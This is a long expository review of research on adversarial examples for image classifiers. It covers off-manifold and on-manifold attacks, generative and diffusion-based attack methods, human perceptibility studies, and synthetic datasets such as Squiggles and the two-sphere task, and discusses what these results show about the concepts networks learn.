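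To see how common the two kinds of perturbation are in ordinary attacks, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared the attacked network's responses with those of four others trained in the same way. With very small perturbations, many successful attacks exploited faults that the other networks didn't share. Beyond a certain size, most successful attacks also changed the other networks' answers. The two kinds also responded differently when the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered images. About 95% of the standard examples kept the attacker's label, whereas about 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum.

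An isolated error that disappears when the image is cropped is poor evidence about the concept a network has learned. Standard attacks of moderate size are better evidence, because separately trained networks make the same mistake on the perturbed images.

### Why do other networks make the same mistake?

Ilyas and colleagues explain why perturbations transfer between networks, which the dimpled manifold model does not. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools all of them. They tested this by training five network designs on relabelled pictures made by attacking a sixth network. Designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by the original attack. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, because networks learn very little from them and they rarely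 fool other networks.

But transfer doesn't require a perturbation to contain class information. Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe a classifier for two classes whose score is the product of two functions. One measures whether an image is nearer to the natural images of one class or the other. The other depends only on the distance d from the manifold:

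(r − d)/(r + d).

This multiplier is 1 on the manifold and becomes negative when d exceeds r, which reverses the label. If two classifiers have the same multiplier, a perturbation that moves an image more than r from the manifold reverses the answers of both. Chen and Liu prove that, in this case, every adversarial example made from a natural image transfers if the attacked classifier has learned a label for that image, even the wrong one. This would explain why attacks designed on inaccurate networks can fool accurate ones.

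The theory shows that a shared response to leaving the manifold is enough for transfer, but it assumes that networks share this response. It also fits two classes better than ten. With ten classes, a negative multiplier reverses the order of all the scores, so the network predicts the class that was least likely, regardless of the attacker's target. In Nakkiran's tests, freshly trained networks predicted the exact class the attacker had chosen 52.1% or 82.5% of the time. Class information in the perturbation explains this more easily than a shared response to leaving the manifold.

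### Interference between features

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap. The network's reading of feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Few features are active in a natural image, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 1, though none of them need have anything to do with cats.

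In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Models with more overlap between features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a standard image classifier, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as unaltered images did. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change the amount of overlap in a real classifier, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability the overlap causes.

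*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which the true class could be calculated after any change to the input. When the network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had to compress the classes so that they overlapped, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction that the overlaps predicted. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations between inputs led networks to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

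The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also changes the scores of other classes. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted these changes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

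Stevinson and colleagues expect such perturbations to leave the manifold, because natural images don't activate features in these combinations. On this account, a network could recognise cats by their ears and whiskers, as people do, and still classify an image as a cat when hundreds of unrelated features interfere. Its learned concept, meaning the set of inputs it classifies as cats, would differ from the human one, but the error would come from how the network stores its features, not from which features it had learned. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but didn't test, that interference also explains the relabelling result, because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features.

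### Buckner's third option

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of the patterns may be artefacts, rather than random errors or properties of the things in the pictures. An artefact is a regular pattern that an instrument produces when it processes a signal. For example, a lens flare is an artefact of a camera. It can reliably indicate where a bright light is, but there is no ring of light in the scene.

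The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example of an artifact that carries information. When someone approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots the jump by about 9% of its height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot accurately marks the position of the jump, but treating it as part of the signal gives the wrong height for the signal.

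A network might likewise turn photographs of cats into a distinctive internal pattern that depends as much on the network's design as on cats. The relabelling experiment can't exclude this, because test accuracy measures only whether a pattern predicts the label. If the pattern is an artefact, part of the network's concept of a cat would reflect how it processes images. An adversarial error would then show neither that the network learned noise nor that it detected a real feature of cats that people miss.

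Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and "grue", a word Goodman defined as green before some future time and blue after it. The observations fit both descriptions, yet people expect the next emerald to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that had helped their ancestors. Networks don't have that history, and success on past examples doesn't by itself favor the features that people find natural.

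Buckner suggests looking for the conditions that produce each kind of pattern, and checking whether very different methods find the same one. Ilyas and colleagues partly did this by comparing several network designs, but designs that process images in similar ways could share an artefact. Mouton and colleagues took the networks they had trained on relabelled medical images and tested them on images with added noise, blurring or compression. Accuracy on most of the collections fell to little better than guessing. This could easily happen if the networks relied on artefacts, but it could also happen if they relied on real patterns in the tissue that are too fine to remain visible after blurring.

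## How are on-manifold adversarial examples found, and do they keep their class?

On-manifold adversarial examples would be better evidence about a classifier's concept than ordinary ones. If a misclassified image could have occurred naturally and its class hasn't changed, nobody can excuse the error by saying that natural images never determined the correct label. But nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs, so researchers look for these examples with generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training data. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the quality of the images these models produce.

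### Searching among codes

An ordinary attack changes pixel values directly. Stutz and colleagues instead change the code from which a generative model produces an image. Their model has an encoder and a decoder, like the autoencoders of Shamir and colleagues, and its codes for real images had only ten numbers each. The attack searches the space of possible codes, called the latent space.

1. Encode the image to get its code z.
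2. Add a small change ζ to the code and decode the result.
3. Show the decoded image to the classifier and compute the loss for the original label y.
4. Work out how each number in the code affects that loss, and adjust ζ to raise it.
5. If any number in ζ has gone past a fixed limit η, move it back to the limit.
6. Return to step 2 with the new ζ, and stop when the classifier changes its answer or the steps run out.

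Written as a formula, the search tries to find

max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over all ζ with |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every i,

where f is the classifier, L is the loss and dec is the decoder. Stutz and colleagues set η to 0.3. They also kept every number in the altered code between −2 and 2, the range in which most codes of real images should lie.

The search can't leave the surface formed by the decoder's outputs. A small change dz in the code changes the image by J·dz, where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, and changes the loss by g·(J·dz), where g is the gradient of the loss in pixel space. The columns of J are tangent to this surface, so any part of g perpendicular to all of them contributes nothing. The search therefore can't use the steep slopes off the manifold that make ordinary attacks so easy, and it succeeds only if the classifier makes a mistake nearby on the surface.

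### One generator for each class

Limiting the latent code doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its class. With a generator trained on all ten digits, a short step in latent space could turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on 5s should produce a 5 from any code, so searching its latent space shouldn't change the class.

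This precaution helps but doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A generator trained only on 5s learns p(x | 5), the probability of an image x among 5s. Whether x is a valid example depends on how p(5 | x) compares with p(6 | x). If people write 5s and 6s equally often, Bayes' rule makes this a comparison of p(x | 5) with p(x | 6), and the generator doesn't estimate p(x | 6).

Suppose that 0.1% of 5s and 1% of 6s are curled into the same shape. A generator of 5s can produce that shape, but an image with it is ten times as likely to be a 6. A classifier that answers "6" is therefore right, though the search would count the image as a successful attack. The search even favours such images, because a good classifier has a high loss on them for the label "5".

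### Digits, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues tried the method on three collections of real images: handwritten digits from EMNIST, small grey pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of celebrities from CelebA, which the classifier had to sort into male and female. Their generators combined an encoder and decoder with another network that learned to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

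On-manifold adversarial examples appeared in all three datasets, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On the digits and clothes, a person could describe the changes, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. Ordinary perturbations of the same images looked like random noise and usually changed the pixel values less. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples weren't very realistic because the generators couldn't model faces well enough.

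Stutz and colleagues checked whether their on-manifold adversarial examples were closer to the manifold than ordinary adversarial examples. They fitted a flat subspace through the 50 nearest neighbours of each EMNIST test image and measured how far the altered image was from it. The on-manifold examples were closer. The subspace is a crude approximation of the manifold, but it doesn't depend on the generator that made the images.

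They also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, classifiers made fewer errors on new test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning errors on new natural inputs. This fits the claim that labels on natural images contain little evidence about how to label anything else, because additional natural images reduced errors on the manifold but had little effect on errors off it.

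The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images weren't close enough to the classifier's errors on real pictures. It also appeared on CelebA even though the faces were unrealistic, so the relationship alone doesn't prove that the images a search finds are natural. An on-manifold example is the same kind of error as a test error, but an attack searches a neighbourhood for the worst image instead of sampling at random as a test set does. It can therefore find a mistake that a test set of 10,000 images would probably miss.

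### Other ways to stay on the manifold

One alternative needs no original image. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, trace this approach to Yang Song and colleagues, who in 2018 introduced "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which have no limit on how much the pixels change. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a rival network can't distinguish from real ones. They searched the generator's images of a chosen class for one that the classifier under attack would mislabel. Because the generator may not produce the requested class, and there was no original photograph to supply a label, they had people label the results.

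*OMG-ATTACK* trains one network to alter images, instead of searching a latent space, and another, the discriminator, to detect which images have been altered. The attacking network has to change the classifier's internal response without the discriminator detecting the alteration. This training failed when each pixel had its own limit, as in most ordinary attacks, because the discriminator could always identify the altered images. It worked with a limit on the average change, which let the network concentrate its changes in a few places. The usual per-pixel limit is poorly suited to natural changes such as a missing collar, which changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest as they were.

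Xiao and colleagues confined some attacks to the directions in which images vary most. For others, they searched the latent space of a class-conditional generative model, which generates images of a chosen class, much as Stutz and colleagues had. They compared this generator attack with an ordinary attack on two kinds of network and measured how often each network still classified images correctly.

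| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Ordinary attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
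| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are the more powerful kind. For networks without adversarial training, their results support this only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). On MNIST the ordinary attack reduced accuracy more, and on ImageNet both attacks reduced it to almost zero. The large differences between the attacks are all in networks with adversarial training, which had learned to resist only one of them.

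### Rarer or stronger?

Stutz and colleagues had difficulty finding on-manifold adversarial examples, while Xiao and colleagues found them more effective than ordinary ones. Both results can be right, because one group constrained its attacks more tightly than the other.

On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues let the ordinary attack change each colour value by up to 8/255 and the generator attack change each of the 128 numbers in the code by up to 0.1. These limits can't be compared directly, because a step of 0.1 in the code may move the image a short or long way, depending on how much the decoder stretches it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the generated examples aren't close to the original images, and they chose the latent-space limits by how good the results looked. Stutz and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for both pixels and codes, but those limits aren't directly comparable either.

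The generator can also cause errors without an attack, because a network trained on sharp photographs may misclassify blurred ones. Xiao and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 generator produced blurred images when they added even a small change to the code. Measuring accuracy on test images that were encoded and decoded with no change to the code would help separate the generator's effect from the attack's, but their comparison has no such control.

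Their own mathematics shows how much this could matter. They analyse a linear generator that keeps the directions in which the data vary most and treats everything else as noise with variance σ². After encoding and decoding, a direction in which the data had variance λ has variance

(λ − σ²)²/λ.

If λ is 100 times σ², the copy keeps 98% of the variance. If λ is only twice σ², it keeps 25%, and the directions that the generator ignores disappear. Fine detail usually varies least, so it loses the largest share of its variance. In their theory, Xiao and colleagues separate the extra loss due to the perturbation from the extra loss due to this change in the images, but the accuracies in the table combine the two effects.

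The distances that Shamir and colleagues measured are a fairer comparison. They were about four to six times as long along the approximate manifold as off it, so off-manifold errors are much easier to find within a short distance. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' theory. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, an ordinary attack can increase the loss in their model without bound, while an on-manifold attack increases it by a finite amount.

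A small natural change to an image can greatly change its pixel values. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel leaves it the same digit, but turns some pixels along its edges from black to white, which is more than three times the usual MNIST limit of 0.3. An attacker who may make any natural-looking change can therefore move much further from the original image than one who must stay within the limit, and may find more errors. Adversarial training prepares a network only for changes within the limit, so it is unsurprising that the MNIST network's accuracy was 95.51% under the attack with that limit and 15.53% under the attack that allowed any natural-looking change. On-manifold errors are rare close to an image and can be common further away, provided the more distant images are still natural and keep their class.

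### Diffusion models

The blur and the unrealistic faces came from weak generators, and generators are now much better. According to *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), diffusion models have become the main tool for making natural-looking adversarial examples. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time until a detailed picture emerges, and a text prompt or class label can guide what the picture shows.

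An attacker adds a further influence to this process. Chen and colleagues describe a formulation by Zhang and colleagues in which adversarial examples come from the distribution

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x).

The factor p_vic is large when the classifier under attack mislabels the image, and p_dis is large when the image remains close to the original. An image is likely only if both factors are large. In the newer methods, a diffusion model supplies p_dis, so "close" can mean similar in content rather than in pixels.

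Huang and Tang use a diffusion model to generate an image of one class and, at each step of the noise removal, nudge the unfinished image towards what the classifier would label as a different class. The finished images fooled the network used to make them, a ResNet-50, 97.6% of the time, and nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average. These rates count an image as an error whenever the classifier's label differs from the class the diffusion model was meant to generate. That label might be correct, however, if the nudges changed what the image shows.

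Chen and colleagues provide evidence that this danger is real. In one version of their method, the diffusion model itself steers the image towards the class that the classifier ranks second. With strong steering, the average accuracy of eleven classifiers fell from 12.1% to 6.1%, but the images also moved further from natural ones. Their FID, which measures the statistical difference between a collection of images and a reference collection, rose from 59.6 to 67.4, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. Chen and colleagues warn that strong steering can introduce features of the competing class. Some of the new errors may therefore be reasonable answers, such as labelling a dog "cat" after the image has acquired a cat's ears and eyes.

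They also developed a version that looks for a small change to the original prompt instead, which increased the FID by at most 0.7. Other methods allow larger changes. NatADiff (2026) uses a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, so it may be unclear which class its images show. A method called ACA, which searches along a low-dimensional manifold inside a diffusion model's latent space, inserted an extra aircraft into one picture and redrew the scenery around a van in another. Adding an aircraft to a picture of an aircraft doesn't change its class, but the result is a new picture rather than a slightly altered photograph, so its label needs checking like that of any other new picture.

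### How natural do the images look to people?

Huang and Tang, and also Chen and colleagues, judge image quality with automatic measures such as FID. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the images instead. They tested three attacks that change an image's colours and three that use diffusion models, with 346 participants in total.

The images came from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly. Each photograph showed exactly one of ImageNet's objects. Each participant saw 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by one of the attacks, mixed together, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images were drawn at random, so participants didn't necessarily see both versions of a picture. Before starting, they had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified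 image in at least five of six pairs. The study used six extra images to check that they were paying attention.

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if an equivalence test showed that the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differed by no more than 0.2. With an ordinary significance test, a small or careless study could fail to detect a real difference, making a perceptible attack seem imperceptible.

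| Attack | How it changes the image | Participants | Images that fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Recolours with a colouring model | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | Recolours regions with colours typical of real scenes | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
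| DiffAttack | Changes a diffusion model's codes | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Samples from the product of two distributions | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Searches a manifold in a diffusion model | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed because they exceeded the permitted difference. AdvPP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, came closest, but its difference of 1.11 was still more than five times the limit. It also fooled the classifier least often. Participants in that experiment rated even the unaltered photographs lower and took longer to answer, which suggests that the altered images made them less sure what a real photograph looked like. NCF fooled the classifier on 92.2% of images, and its results looked the least real.

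The diffusion-based attacks did better overall than the colour-based ones, though SemAdv, the simplest of the six, received higher ratings than every attack except AdvPP. ACA's score matters most because ACA is explicitly designed to stay on a manifold. Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract-looking main object and little background detail. A diffusion model's manifold evidently includes many pictures that people wouldn't accept as photographs, at least where an attacker searches it for errors.

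The automatic measures ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order. NCF had the best combined score across eight of them, and AdvPP and ACA had the worst. NCF scored far better than the other attacks on one of the eight that is closely related to FID, so a good FID score is weak evidence that adversarial images look natural.

The study by Fazlija and colleagues has its own limits. They used an adversarially trained classifier, which they suggest may take more conspicuous changes to fool than an ordinary network. Participants also knew that some images were modified and looked for signs of it, as few people do when they glance at a photograph. More importantly, participants didn't say what the images showed. A lizard with an implausible red tint may look "definitely modified" and still obviously be a lizard. The ratings are therefore evidence that the images left the manifold, but they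 don't show how many also changed class.

### What a valid example requires

To show that a classifier's concept differs from people's, an on-manifold adversarial example must look natural, people must agree on its class, and the classifier must be clearly wrong.

The classifier's training data should set the standard for looking natural. Fazlija and colleagues compare altered images with other ImageNet photographs, which are often old, badly lit and low in resolution. But an image can pass this test without being on the manifold. People don't notice the faint noise in many ordinary adversarial examples, so they might well rate those as real too. A generator's output may similarly fool a classifier through traces too fine to see, rather than through a visible change such as a missing collar. Chen and colleagues tested one latent-space attack whose images were so close to the decision boundary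 that many returned to their original class when saved as ordinary 8-bit files. An error that disappears when the colours are rounded isn't evidence that a missing collar caused it. If the collar is the cause, photographs of real pullovers without collars should produce the same mistake.

The most common label isn't enough to show that an image has kept its class. Fazlija and colleagues' formal definition requires that the label people choose most often stay the same after the change. Suppose that 40% of viewers call a digit a 5, 35% call it a 6 and the rest aren't sure. The most common label is still "5", but it would be hard to call a classifier wrong for answering "6". A stricter rule, such as the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required, would exclude such cases. Viewers should also see the altered image without the original beside it, and be free to answer "neither". Otherwise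 they may simply give the original's label.

A classifier is clearly wrong only if people reject its answer. Many photographs contain several objects, so a classifier that outputs "desk" when the official label is "laptop" may be correct. Fazlija and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing photographs with exactly one correct label. A generator can reintroduce it by adding an object, so the finished image must also have exactly one correct label. The generator's intended class isn't proof that the classifier is wrong. If a generator meant to produce 5s makes a shape that a classifier labels a 6, either model could have learned the concept incorrectly.

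Few published examples have passed all these checks. The 8 without a tail and the pullover without a collar are plausible candidates, because the changes are easy to see and don't seem to affect the class, but Stutz and colleagues relied on their generators for the labels. Song and colleagues asked people for labels, but Fazlija and colleagues say the designs of this study and several later ones could not support statistically significant conclusions.

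When an example does pass, it undermines both the off-manifold reply and the claim, granted in the concept-divergence argument, that the two concepts coincide on natural images. How much the concepts differ depends on how common such images are. If a classifier is wrong about ten of the 10,000 natural ways a particular bird might have appeared, an attacker who searches well will find one of the ten, even though the classifier agrees with people on 99.9% of those images. An attack's success rate measures the share of photographs for which the search found at least one error. To determine how far the two concepts diverge on the manifold, we also need to know how many images around each photograph the classifier gets wrong.

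## What errors remain when the manifold is known exactly?

With photographs, researchers have to rely on generative models or viewers' labels to estimate whether an altered image is still natural and whether its class has changed. Synthetic data remove this uncertainty. If a program draws every picture from a list of numbers, any permitted list gives a picture on the manifold, and the program can work out the picture's true class from the same list. An attacker who only changes those numbers to other permitted values therefore stays on the manifold.

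### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats built a dataset of this kind, called Squiggles. Each picture shows one curve on a 60 by 60 grid of grey pixels, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself, which people can do by looking.

The program starts from a latent code of 1,200 numbers, which describe 300 waves. It traces the curve by adding the waves together, so that at time t the pen is at

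(x, y) = Σ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ),

where wave i has a horizontal size aᵢ, a vertical size bᵢ, a frequency ωᵢ and a starting phase φᵢ. The program calculates 100 points along the curve, scales and centres them, and shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. To find the true label, it joins the points with straight lines and checks whether the lines cross. The picture depends only on the two coordinates of each point, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600.

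Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66,355,200 curves without repeating any. That is about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set, so a shortage of natural examples could hardly explain the network's errors. The network labelled 98.75% of new curves correctly, whereas always answering "doesn't cross" would score 65.2%. The same architecture scored only 89.35% when trained on 32,758 curves, and 97.95% with about two million. The network trained on the full set was also right on 98.72% of curves drawn from polynomials instead of waves, so it hadn't just learned quirks of the wave formula.

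### Excusable and blatant errors

Some of the remaining 1.25% of errors might be reasonable. To find out, Kindermans and Staats estimated how close each curve was to the true boundary between the classes. They changed its latent code by larger and larger amounts, had the program recompute the true label each time, and recorded the smallest change that created or removed a crossing. They chose the direction of each change with a separate network trained on the polynomial curves, so that the tested network's errors were less likely to affect the estimate. The search could miss a smaller change that also crosses the boundary, so each estimate is an upper limit on the distance.

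The smallest change Kindermans and Staats tried, 0.01875, was enough to alter the true label of 53% of the misclassified curves, but only 6% of curves in general. In many of the misclassified pictures, the crossing is hard to spot. They call such errors *excusable*. An error is *blatant* if the curve is far from the true boundary, as when the network labels a wide loop that plainly crosses itself "doesn't cross".

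They then attacked the network in two ways. The pixel-space attack could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.15. Such a change averages less than one of the 255 brightness steps per pixel and is very hard to see. This attack reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The altered curves were typically no closer to the true boundary than other curves, and many of the errors were blatant.

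The latent-space attack changed the code instead, so it could produce only genuine curves. The attack was most effective at size 0.075, where accuracy was still 94.8%. The curves it found were closer to the true boundary than most, but not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes. They also looked ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats claim that people find these curves hard, but they based this on looking at the pictures themselves and did not test it with viewers.

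Excusable errors have a rough counterpart in photographs. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people score only about 90% on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, because roughly 10% of the images no longer fit their original label. A classifier's new answer on those images is not a blatant error and may even be right.

### Can we compare the two limits?

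The latent-space attack had much more room than the pixel attack, even though its limit was a smaller number (0.075 versus 0.15). Under the program's shading formula, shifting every point of a 100-pixel-long curve a seventy-fifth of a pixel to one side changes the picture by a length of about 0.15, which is all the pixel attack was allowed. A latent change of 0.075 can move part of a curve by roughly a whole pixel, as estimated from the wave formula. An attacker who had to obey both limits could hardly alter the curve at all.

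Kindermans and Staats also tried latent changes of up to 4.8, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Larger changes often turned the curve into an easier one, or created or removed a crossing, in which case the program updated the true label. Because they could recompute the labels, their comparison is more reliable than the one by Xiao and colleagues, who couldn't.

However, the search moves in whatever direction raises the loss for the original label, which often takes it across the true boundary, where the network's new answer is correct. A search that avoided crossing the boundary might find more errors, so the worst-case accuracy on curves within the same limits may be lower than the 94.8% this search reached.

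### Labels for the space around the curves

If the network fails off the manifold because it had no labelled examples there, adding some should help. Kindermans and Staats added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training and kept each curve's label. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes, although a few were on curves relatively far from it.

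This is good evidence for the no-evidence version of the off-manifold reply. But the noise doesn't fill the space near the curves. Over 3,600 pixels, noise of this strength has a length of about 4.8 and is rarely much shorter, so almost no training picture lay within 0.15 of a clean curve.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain how labels so far away can prevent errors so close. Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the copies with noise of standard deviation σ. Then the distance from the clean picture to the boundary is

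d = σ · k(μ),

where k(μ) is the number of standard deviations above average that a value from a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. The noise is long only because it has a small component in each of thousands of directions. In the single direction that leads to the boundary, it typically moves a picture by only σ. With σ at 0.08, a network that gets at least 97% of the noisy copies right must therefore have its boundary at least 0.15 away. Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers roughly follow this formula.

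Noise training was less effective in larger pictures.

| Picture size | Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | Strongest in latent space | 94.8% |
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | Pixel space, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| 60 × 60 | With noise | Pixel space, length 0.15 | 92.84% |
| 120 × 120 | Ordinary | None | 99.59% |
| 120 × 120 | Ordinary | Strongest in latent space | 98.62% |
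| 120 × 120 | With noise | Pixel space, length 0.15 | 96.50% |
| 120 × 120 | With noise | Pixel space, length 0.30 | 88.52% |

The larger pictures have four times as many pixels, so an attack that changes each pixel by the same amount as before is twice as long. The fair comparison is therefore between 92.84% and 88.52%. Without noise training, the network also became easier to attack in pixel space, even though it made fewer mistakes on the manifold. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* predicts this pattern for simple networks, because needlessly high resolution adds dimensions to the input space but not to the data. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to work at every scale, since the volume around the manifold grows exponentially.

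### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues reached similar conclusions earlier with FONTS, their dataset of artificial letters. Each 28-by-28-pixel picture shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, and a program shifts, shears, resizes and rotates the letter. Six numbers control these changes, so the pictures of one letter in one font form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

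Ordinary adversarial examples left this surface almost perpendicularly. Stutz and colleagues checked 4,377 of them by varying the six numbers to find the nearest picture of the same letter in the same font. But a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to the surface, so the result shows that the examples were off the manifold, not that networks are especially sensitive in perpendicular directions.

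As in their experiments with generative models, more training data made on-manifold errors rarer but left the success rate of ordinary attacks about the same. An inaccurate generator can't explain the pattern here, because the manifold is known exactly.

Some labels can be ambiguous even when the program that generates the images is known exactly. FONTS rotates letters by up to 90 degrees, so an H on its side can look like an I, but the attack always treats the letter the program started from as correct. Kindermans and Staats criticise this kind of set-up for treating each class as a separate manifold. An attack on FONTS never crosses a true boundary between classes, so it can't measure how close a letter is to one.

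### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A well-trained network can have more than a few errors on the manifold besides the hard cases, although these results might suggest otherwise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a much simpler task. The inputs are points in a 500-dimensional space, each on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier only has to measure a point's distance from the centre to tell which sphere it is on.

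Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. They then attacked it on the manifold, moving a point in the direction that raised the loss and rescaling it after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

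A simpler network shows what can go wrong. It squares its hidden values and adds them up, so that after a rotation of the axes its score for a point z is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and it answers "outer" when the score is positive. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched or squashed sphere. At the point where axis i meets the inner sphere, the score is αᵢ − 1, which has to be negative. Where the axis meets the outer sphere, the score is 1.69αᵢ − 1, which has to be positive. The network is therefore perfect only if all 500 weights lie between about 0.592 and 1.

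After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range. It still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

A made-up case shows how so many wrong weights can give right answers. Suppose half the weights are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. Let s be the share of a point's squared length that lies along the axes with the larger weight. On the inner sphere, the score is

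1.2s + 0.4(1 − s) − 1 = 0.8s − 0.6,

which gives the wrong answer only if s is above 0.75. In 500 dimensions, s is between 0.44 and 0.56 for about 95% of random points, and it exceeds 0.75 for fewer than one in a trillion. But an attacker can raise it from 0.5 to 0.75 by moving a point just 0.26. The errors in the weights cancel out for a random point, but not for one that an attacker chooses.

### Why rare errors can be close to everything

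Gilmer and colleagues proved that on these spheres any classifier with a small error rate has errors close to most points. If it misclassifies a share μ of a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

k(μ)/√n.

For an error rate of one in a billion, k is about 6, so in 500 dimensions the distance is at most about 0.27. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. Even if all the errors sit in a single cap around one pole, the cap has to extend almost to the equator to contain any appreciable share of the sphere. The trained networks came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors on fully trained networks.

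A version of the theorem also covers Squiggles, where the program draws three quarters of each latent code from normal distributions and the rest, the phases, from a uniform distribution. It implies that with an error rate of 1.25%, at least half of all curves lie within a latent distance of 5.6 of a misclassified one, while two random codes are typically about 61 apart. Kindermans and Staats found few errors but searched only up to a distance of 4.8, so they probably missed many that were farther away.

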